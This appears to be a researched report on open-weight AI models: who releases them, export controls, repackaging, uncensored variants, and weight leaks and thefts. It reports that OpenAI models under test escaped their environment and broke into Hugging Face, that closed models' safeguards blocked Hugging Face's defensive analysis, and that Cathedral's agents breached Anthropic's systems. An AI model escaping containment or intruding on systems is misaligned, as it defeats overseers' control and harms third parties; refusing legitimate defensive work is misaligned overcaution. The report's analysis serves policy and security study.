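Moonshot's new condition targets companies that host its model and sell access to it. These hosts compete with Moonshot's own service but did not pay for the training. Lambert argues that computing power is now so scarce that hosts of open models face little price competition and can earn large margins. A revenue threshold lets the developer claim a share of what these hosts earn without closing the model to everyone else. Google, by contrast, loosened its terms with Gemma 4.

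A change of leadership can also put releases in doubt. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and the company rejected his offer to return. His departure could weaken open models and help OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Lambert expects NVIDIA's generous funding for open models to end because they were Huang's personal bet.

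NVIDIA has announced no such change. In its December press release, it promised Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027 and listed open models for robotics, driving and biology. But work on these models probably began long before Huang left, so they are weak evidence of what NVIDIA will fund later.

### Possible limits from Beijing

In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign that China's government was about to change its policy, but they warned that a security threat or a serious accident could prompt it to. By the following summer the commerce ministry was discussing limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three unnamed sources. The report says the talks covered the most advanced models, both closed and open. Two of the sources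 said that any limits might apply only to future models.

The same report describes a proposal from a May meeting of Chinese legal experts. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would stay inside China or remain unpublished. Under such a system, a company like Alibaba could keep releasing small models while withholding its best. The government proposed export controls in October, so the idea did not end with the July talks.

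Chinese officials have two reasons to intervene. Like American officials, they increasingly treat advanced AI as a national asset. Uren also doubts that they will long tolerate the release of increasingly powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

### What US export controls can and cannot do

The Entity List is a US Commerce Department list of foreign organisations. American firms often need a licence to supply them with specified goods, software or technology, as Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) explains. Listing a developer of open models can block its legal supply of advanced chips, making its next model slower or more expensive to train.

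Being on the list does not stop a developer from publishing models. Z.ai was added in January 2025 and has since released GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Nobody knows how much better those models would have been with more American chips.

In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models and of using export-controlled NVIDIA servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Moonshot had already promised to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and it released them that month.

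On 23 November the Commerce Department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, and six other companies, citing a risk that they would divert advanced computing equipment to unauthorised users. It did not list Alibaba as a whole. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) notes that the department will normally refuse licences for the listed companies, but that the listing is neither a criminal conviction nor a ban on all business with them. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and denied diverting chips, according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026).

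The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it links to the Chinese military. It added Alibaba and Baidu in June, barring them from US defence contracts but not from other US business (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD*).

Export controls work quickly on a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The US directive of June 2026 covered only foreign users of Anthropic's two models, but the company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work on published models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chip suppliers, hubs and cloud companies are plausible chokepoints, but pressure on them does not remove existing copies.

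A US ban on Chinese models would have the same limit. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that developers elsewhere would keep using them, and so would attackers. Controls on American open models would require developers to check who each user was, which would end open access. An article in Just Security adds that this would do little about misuse inside the United States.

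### Campaigns for wider release

Some people push for openness by lawful means. In the summer of 2026, an industry campaign opposed US officials' suggested restrictions on Chinese open models, arguing that open models promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to specialised uses.

The safety argument against the campaigners starts from the fact that people can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found this quick and easy, and a July report in which the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That same month, OpenAI was testing some of its models with their safeguards off when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If the gap stays that small, anyone will soon be able to download a model with similar abilities.

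Advocates of open models draw the opposite lesson from the same incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone. Advocates also argue, for example in a Just Security article, that curbs on American open models would only push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

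The Hugging Face case shows that defenders need models that will handle attack code, but not that everyone does, since a developer could give vetted defenders access to a restricted model. The argument about Chinese models is strong against a ban, but weaker against Tech Policy Press's position that there should be no ban and that developers of both open and closed models should reduce foreseeable risks. Even Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, thinks a major hack driven by a Chinese open model is a matter of time, and fears that badly designed regulation will follow.

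Ordinary users also campaign for releases, usually of models that a company has retired. For example, some GPT-4o users have asked OpenAI for the model's weights. A retired model earns little, so its owner would lose less by publishing it than by publishing a current one. An old model also adds little to what newer open models can already do. But the owner could no longer withdraw the model if someone later found a serious fault. Asking for a release is lawful and does not make someone a leaker.

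### Who will still be releasing in two years?

Alibaba has one of the more lasting reasons to release models, because Qwen's popularity helps its cloud business even when the company is no longer trying to catch up. But it can get most of that benefit by releasing small and medium-sized models and keeping the largest for paying customers. NVIDIA will also keep wanting to sell chips, but its new leadership may decide that other spending would do more to sell them.

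Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are less certain to keep releasing their models. They did so to become known, which they now are. Li's "right now" suggests that Z.ai saw openness as a response to its position at the time, and MiniMax has shareholders who will expect revenue. These companies will probably tighten their licences further before they close their best models. A single decision in Beijing could also stop all the Chinese developers from releasing models, a risk the other developers don't share.

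Ai2 and the Swiss AI initiative are the least likely to stop releasing models, since openness is the purpose of their work. But they depend on outside funding and could fall behind as training becomes more expensive. National programmes such as South Korea's last as long as governments keep paying for them.

Developers kept openly releasing highly capable models through the autumn, including large ones from Z.ai, Meta, Reflection and Mistral, although Uren had suspected in July that the run was ending. Most of these developers will probably still publish something in late 2028, but fewer are likely to publish their best models. Counting releases won't reveal this change, because a company that holds back its flagship and releases ten small models looks more active than before.

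## Who modifies and repackages models after release?

Most people who run a large open-weight model use a version that someone other than its developer has compressed, converted to another file format or trained further. Volunteers, small companies and hobbyists do most of this work, and on Hugging Face they publish many more versions of the leading models than the developers do.

### From the developer's files to a home computer

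Developers commonly store each weight of a language model in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the files for a model with 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. A powerful gaming graphics card has about 24 gigabytes of memory.

A repackager downloads the files and quantizes them. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the model shrinks to 70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 gigabytes. The file also stores the scales. If each block of 32 weights shares one 16-bit scale, the scales add half a bit per weight, for a total of about 39 gigabytes. The repackager usually also converts the model to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers. Other formats, such as MLX for Apple's chips, suit other hardware.

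A fine-tuner adapts the model to a task. Retraining all 70 billion weights takes far more memory than running the model, so many hobbyists train an adapter, a small file of adjustments. In the most common method, LoRA, the fine-tuner keeps each table of weights *W* unchanged and trains two smaller tables, *B* and *A*. The model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights together, or 0.4% as many. The fine-tuner can publish the adapter alone or merge it into the weights and publish a complete model.

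The user then downloads the 4-bit file. It still doesn't fit on the graphics card, but llama.cpp can keep part of the model in the computer's main memory, which makes the model run more slowly.

Fine-tuning often comes before compression. *llmfit benchmarks*, a table of speed tests, includes a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B that an account named Jackrong published in GGUF format. A user ran a 4-bit file of it on a 24-gigabyte home graphics card at about 93 tokens per second. The version's name suggests that Jackrong trained it on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who does that without Anthropic's consent is a distiller as well as a fine-tuner.

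Several repackagers often convert the same model. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, by the pseudonymous tester oobabooga (2026), compared 87 compressed versions of one Qwen model from seven uploaders. A search for exact copies of the developer's files would miss all 87. The benchmark used KL divergence to measure how far each version's predictions differed from the original's. For each token, this is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and the compressed version assign to a candidate. The sum is zero if the probabilities are identical. If the original gives two candidates 90% and 10% and the compressed version gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04.

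### Who does the work

The table lists some of the busiest repackagers. Download shares are for models created in the year to August 2025.

| Account | What it does | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | Converts language models for LM Studio, a desktop program | 16.4% of downloads |
| comfy | Repackages image and video models for ComfyUI, a program for generating pictures | 5.4% of downloads |
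| mlx-community | Converts models for Apple's chips | 2.6% of downloads; about 4,000 members |
| Unsloth | Publishes compressed versions and versions ready for fine-tuning | Third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face |
| mradermacher | Converts models on request; describes itself as a team | About 3,000 public discussions of requests; 23 versions of Qwen3.6-27B |
| bartowski | Converts language models to GGUF | 26 versions of Qwen3.6-27B |

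Longpre and colleagues say the first three together account for "over 22%" of recent downloads, although the three shares in their ranking add up to 24.4%. They compare these groups to cloud providers because both let people use models they could not otherwise run.

The study also found a broader shift from companies to individuals. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69.2% in the years up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. The share of volunteer groups, which the study calls community organisations, grew from zero to 9.6%.

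Image generation explains the rise in individual users better than quantized (compressed) language models, which explain little of it. After the release of the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, thousands of people published adapters for particular artistic styles. Individual users' share had already reached 34.0% in 2023, when quantized models made up only 1.1% of downloads. Quantized models grew later, to 12.2% of downloads in 2025.

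Not all of these users are repackagers. An individual account named Bingsu publishes adetailer, a set of small models that find faces and hands in generated pictures so that other software can redraw them. When the study excludes downloads of models more than a year old, adetailer ties with Google's BERT for the largest share of downloads since 2020.

### Counting derivatives

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 2.6 times the total for Meta, according to Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. The Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the autumn report, according to 凤凰网, and that increase fits the earlier pace.

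Alibaba's own figure is almost twice as high. The company told reporters in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba may be counting models on other hubs, such as its own ModelScope, or using a looser definition of a derivative.

Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54, or 0.2%, of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, The AI Wire reports. The number of repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running and training models.

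Unsloth's place in the ranking shows a weakness in such counts. Unsloth compresses and converts other developers' models, and fine-tuners often start from its copy and name that copy as the parent. For example, *llmfit benchmarks* lists Unsloth's copy of Qwen3.5-27B, not Alibaba's original, as the parent of Jackrong's Qwopus3.5-27B. If Hugging Face credits only the listed parent, its figure for Qwen is too low.

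The number of derivatives is a poor measure of use, since 1.5% of all model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. It is also a poor measure of how many people make derivatives, because a single account, RichardErkhov, has published more than 26,000 models, most of them through automated conversion.

### Models with safety training removed

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with malware. Some fine-tuners publish versions without that training, usually under the label "uncensored". They are modifying the model rather than taking it, because the original developer published the weights. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow such changes, though a custom licence with a usage policy may not.

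People use these models for fiction, sexual role-play, security work and crime. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company 10a Labs, found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

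To find uncensored models, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly indicate missing safety training and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. It also checked everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as false positives. The remaining results cover January 2024 to early March 2026 and include 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models.

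At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 made copies. About a quarter of the accounts that made originals also made copies, so there were roughly 1,800 accounts in all. Most accounts that made originals made only one.

In November 2025 a new tool automated the work, and from then on people published about 338 originals a month, up from about 89. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves more than 150 a month not attributed to it. Either other methods grew as well or some people used the tool without saying so. Many originals include no information about how they were made.

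An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), started from a small set of known uncensored models and used machine learning on the links between models to find others. It identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. The number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. That last figure is nearly ten times the number of originals 10a Labs found for the same period. 10a Labs found 2.4 compressed copies for each original, which can explain only part of the gap, so Lin and colleagues probably also used a broader definition.

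The models Lin and colleagues studied averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total, but a few popular models raise the average. The tenth most downloaded, a chat model named starchat-β, had 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. Hub statistics also include downloads by automated software, so the number of people who use these models is unknown, but certainly far below 179 million.

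Both studies looked for models only on Hugging Face, and nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement. Searches by name also miss models with innocuous names and catch some whose makers exaggerate. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, which means many of them still refuse some. Despite these problems, two different methods both showed strong growth.

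Fine-tuners choose whatever base models are popular. The share of new uncensored repositories built on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Qwen, and has since stayed close to half. Companies also take part. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from an established fine-tuner, and volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

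Developers have no reliable way to prevent this. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature. It cites some evidence that leaving harmful topics out of the training data works better than other methods.

### Copies that outlive the original

Repackagers make it hard to withdraw a model. In August 2024, the American company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other people uploaded it again. In the ranking by Longpre and colleagues, two of these re-uploads accounted for 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads of new models over the following year, together more than DeepSeek's R1. The model dated from 2022, but the re-uploads counted as new because their repositories were new. The study covers only models that were still public when the researchers collected their data, so it includes these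 copies but not the withdrawn original.

10a Labs argues that removing an original uncensored model does little to reduce its availability, because copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites such as Ollama. This is convincing for popular models, but the number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the remaining originals average about two. Some probably have no copies, and a hub could remove those effectively.

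Repackaging can also hide who developed the original model. 10a Labs could not identify the base model for 6.3% of its entries, mostly repackaged models with custom names and no recorded parent. The true share is probably higher, since a keyword search is least likely to find models whose uploaders have hidden what they are. The name Qwopus still hints at Qwen, but an uploader can choose a name that gives no clue to the base model. Investigators then have to test the model's weights to identify it.

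Licence information also gets lost. Models without a documented licence drew 31.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 17.3% in the years to 2022, according to Longpre and colleagues. Those figures include original models, so they don't show how often repackagers are responsible. A repackager who removes the notice from a model under MIT or Apache 2.0 breaks the licence, and later users may not know which terms apply.

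The busiest repackagers are easy to watch. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed uncensored copies, and one of them, mradermacher, made 2,905. Mradermacher takes requests in public and usually keeps the original model's name in its titles, so its pages show which models people want and where the copies came from. 10a Labs concludes that action against a few such accounts would affect more copies than action against the many people who make the originals. The effect might not last, because conversion takes few resources and is largely automated. Another of the three accounts, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of its models survive elsewhere.

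## Who has leaked or stolen model weights?

At least six leaks of restricted weights have become public since 2022. Only one, from the American company behind NovelAI, appears to have begun with a break-in. In the others, someone with lawful access to the weights probably passed them on. No government has publicly admitted to stealing a model's weights, and no victim has publicly proved that one did.

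### Six leaks

Most of these models appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, or spread through BitTorrent.

| Date | Model and owner | Who had lawful access | Suspected source | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, Stability AI | Researchers with early access | Unknown | 4chan |
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image model, Anlatan | Anlatan's staff | Outside intruder | Probably 4chan, then GitHub |
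| March 2023 | LLaMA, Meta | Approved researchers | Someone with approved access | BitTorrent link on 4chan |
| June–July 2023 | SDXL 0.9, Stability AI | Approved researchers and testers | Unknown | BitTorrent sites |
| January 2024 | miqu-1-70b, Mistral | A few early-access customers | A customer's employee | Hugging Face and 4chan |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | Not public | Unknown | Hugging Face and 4chan |

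What happened next varied more.

| Model | Time to wide copying | Owner's response | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Days | Regretted the leak, then released the model as planned | Pornographic deepfakes of celebrities |
| NovelAI's image model | Eight weeks at most | Sent takedown notices | Versions for weaker computers |
| LLaMA | Days | Sent takedown notices but kept releasing models | Laptop versions and chatbots |
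| SDXL 0.9 | Weeks at most | Opened the model to everyone | Unclear |
| miqu-1-70b | Days | Confirmed the leak and asked for credit | Tests and a converted version |
| Llama 3.1 405B | A day at most | Released the model the next day | Early tests |

No well-documented leak of restricted weights seems to have followed between August 2024 and early December 2026.

### NovelAI

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and images. Its owner, Anlatan, added image generation on 3 October 2022 and suffered a data breach three days later. The image model was Anlatan's own version of Stable Diffusion. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion by then, but Anlatan kept its version private, which made it a restricted model.

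In a takedown notice published by GitHub (2022), Anlatan complained that it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The user's repository held links to the leaked files and a copy of Anlatan's server software. The repository was labelled as a version for graphics cards with little memory, so someone had already begun to repackage the leak.

Other people had copied the repository too. GitHub treats each of these copies, called forks, as a separate repository that a complainant must list, and Anlatan listed 23. Even if GitHub removed every fork, the files would remain on the sites the forks linked to.

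Anlatan probably complained to Google as well. An anonymous post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes two notices dated 12 November about online notebooks that distributed the leaked model files. The author also accuses the publisher of Anything V3.0, another image model, of copyright infringement. Other users dismissed the post as spam. The notices are consistent with Anlatan's complaint to GitHub, but they don't show that Anything V3.0 came from the leak.

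Bengio and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. The most likely exception is NovelAI. An intruder apparently took a restricted model, and its owner confirmed that people were sharing it. But it isn't publicly known who the intruder was or whether the same person posted the files.

### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta began offering LLaMA to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Applicants had to accept a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, a 4chan user posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. The package contained four models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights.

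Futurism concluded that someone with early access had most likely leaked Meta's model, since Meta had intended that version only for researchers and governments. Meta has apparently never identified the leaker. If all the approved researchers received identical files, Meta could not have told from the leaked copy whose it was.

Meta may also have approved people too readily. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites numerous Reddit comments saying that the company gave access without asking many questions. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that the vetting seemed minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Hawley's office. Neither the commenters nor the senators had seen Meta's records. Even strict vetting can only reduce the risk of a leak, because a single dishonest recipient can share the weights.

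Meta did not deny the leak. Boughedda reports that Meta told the news site Vice it wanted to share advanced models with researchers who could help evaluate and improve them. Meta also asked sites including GitHub and Hugging Face to take copies down. It said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023), and in July it released Llama 2 with open weights.

People quickly got LLaMA running on ordinary hardware. One programmer ran the version with 13 billion weights on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, that version takes up 26 gigabytes. Another user ran the largest version on a single NVIDIA data-centre chip.

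A software engineer, Alfredo Ortega, turned LLaMA into a chatbot for the messaging service Discord, and users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said his copy was a legitimate download, so this misuse may not have resulted from the leak. The leak was most useful to people willing to ignore the licence. Stanford researchers who had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, by contrast, withheld their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

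In a letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023), Hawley and Blumenthal warned that people could use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how the company had assessed those risks. They did not measure how much the leak added to the potential for misuse.

### Mistral's "miqu"

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it that day. According to VentureBeat, the Hugging Face page said the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Users guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

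The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most users' tests and came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, because it had released Mixtral through BitTorrent without much explanation.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak a few days later and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the leaked model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. Mistral had finished the main training by the day it released Mistral 7B in September 2023.

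Mensch did not explain how Mistral traced the employee, but he mentioned that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a file. Mistral also had few customers to check, whereas Meta had given LLaMA to a much larger group. The leaker is the employee rather than the customer, because the customer was allowed to use the file but the employee had no permission to publish it.

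The leaked model was a quantized copy, and another user soon converted it to an unquantized format and published the result. This kind of conversion makes a model easier to fine-tune but cannot recover the lost precision. If quantization rounded a weight from 0.37 to 0.4, the converted file still contains 0.4.

Mistral showed no sign of wanting the model removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the person who posted it "might consider attribution". An old model built on Llama 2 was worth little to the company, and the attention helped promote its newer ones. Anlatan had more to lose, because its customers were paying to use the model that had leaked.

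### Leaks shortly before release

Stability AI and Meta were about to publish three of the six models anyway. Posting them early still counts as a leak because the owner had not yet agreed to publication, but it had much less effect on who could get them.

Stable Diffusion leaked on 4chan in August 2022, before its official release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August and records that 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) dates the public release to 22 August. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" and pointed to a safety filter included with the software. Mind Matters (2022) notes that users could turn the filter off. They could also do this with the official release, so the leak only gave abusers access several days earlier.

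In June 2023, Stability AI offered its next major image model, SDXL 0.9, to researchers who applied with an academic email address. It planned a full open release of version 1.0 for mid-July. Version 0.9 soon appeared on BitTorrent sites. Civitai, a hub for image models, uploaded a copy but kept it locked while waiting for Stability's permission. Civitai also warned that people were circulating malicious files disguised as SDXL. Stability then quietly made version 0.9 available to everyone.

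Llama 3.1 405B allegedly appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan on 22 July 2024, according to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*. Meta released it the next day, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, so few people could have downloaded it and found a machine large enough to run it before the official release.

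### Incidents that look like weight leaks

Headlines often call an incident a model leak or theft when no weights were leaked or stolen. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on a server. Someone with the code could copy the tool and learn about Anthropic's plans, but would still have to send requests to a model that someone else controls.

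The "model theft" in the OECD's title refers to distillation, not stolen weights. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities.

Two incidents involving Anthropic's Mythos model also fall outside the count. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported a data leak that revealed the model's existence. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people who had reportedly used the model without authorisation, which does not require the weights.

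A hacker also broke into Suno, an AI music company. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* describes stolen source code, information about training data and customer records. The NovelAI breach also exposed source code, but it belongs in the count because Anlatan itself complained about leaked model files.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Stealing weights from a well-defended company is harder than posting a file one already has. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation.

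| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | About ten | Months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

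Insiders are in class 3 even when they act alone and spend nothing, because their access makes up for their lack of resources. The report matches each class with a security level, so a company at level 3 should be able to stop most attacks from class 3 but could still lose its weights to a state. RAND thought protection against class 5 would take years of further work. It used the same scale in a shorter brief later in 2024, *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*.

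The scale fits the known leaks poorly. Whoever leaked LLaMA or miqu probably did not have to defeat any security, because the owner had already handed over the file. A company could therefore reach a high security level on its own servers and still lose a model through a customer. NovelAI's model was stolen in a break-in, but too little about it is public to place the intruder in a class.

RAND's headcounts are also based on people doing most of the work. An attacker with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may now need fewer people and less time than the table lists.

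### Insiders in court

In the best-known prosecution, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means taking trade secrets while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, in this case China's.

Ding, an insider at Google, stole thousands of pages about the chips and software that run its AI data centres, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The documents could help someone build a data centre for training models, but they did not contain any model weights.

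In a second case, which is still open, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 and accused the engineer of hiding an audio recorder in the company's executive conference room in San Francisco. Officials say the recorder was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted.

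*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, and the company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The complaint alleges that the engineer, who joined in July 2025, was not authorised to enter the room, and that security staff later found a similar recorder in the engineer's bag. No court has tested the prosecution's allegations.

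OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and dismissed the engineer, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* reports that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Even if the jury convicts, the case will count as spying on an AI company rather than weight theft.

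None of the people behind the six leaks appears to have faced criminal charges. In most cases, nobody outside the company knows who was responsible.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which lets outsiders look for security flaws within set rules. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's government efficiency office, founded the startup, which sells security tools to companies and the US government.

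The agents got into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours, through third-party software the company used for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salaries, job offers and internal messages about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Washington Post.

The 12 hours do not include the several days that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

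Anthropic said that the intrusion did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Anthropic also found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. This is the company's own account, but Cathedral had good reason to mention any weights it had reached, and it listed none.

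Cathedral called the intrusion a wake-up call for American companies, because flaws in ordinary business software had exposed one of the most advanced AI developers. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

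Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, although every company struggles with the same risk.

Both companies could be right about the main point. Cathedral showed that an outsider could get into Anthropic's internal systems, but not that the same outsider could reach the model weights. Salary data and staff messages could still help a thief choose an employee to bribe or deceive.

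### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

An AI system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody had told it to attack the company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that models it was testing had caused the breach, and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. Delangue called the incident "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*.

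A hub is an attractive target for a weight thief because it stores models from thousands of developers. Most of the files are public, so there is little reason to steal them, but hubs also host private repositories and models that only approved users may download. Someone who broke into a hub could try to access many developers' restricted models at once. An intruder might also do harm without stealing anything, by replacing a popular public model with an altered copy.

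If an actor must be a person or organisation, the responsible actor in this case is OpenAI, although it did not intend the attack. An investigator looking only for a hostile group with a motive would have missed OpenAI.

### Why secret theft would be missing

The publicly known cases involve people with early access, an unidentified intruder, an insider convicted of taking documents, security researchers, and AI models being tested. No one in these cases has been shown to have stolen weights for a government, or to have taken a leading company's weights and kept them private.

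Leaks become public because the leaker's aim is to publish the model. Users were discussing miqu within hours, and Mistral confirmed its origin within days. If a thief runs a stolen model in private, outsiders have no file to examine, and the owner may not notice the theft because copying a file leaves the original in place. Ding copied documents for about a year before Google, which has far better security than most companies, discovered it.

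An owner that does discover a theft may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, or because investigators have asked it to. Even if it announces the theft, it may not know whether the thief was a criminal group or a state.

Suppose thieves had secretly taken weights ten times, and each theft had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that all ten would stay secret is about 60% (0.95^10). If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of all ten staying secret would be about 0.1%. A lack of known thefts is therefore good evidence against theft only if most thefts become public, and nobody knows what share does.

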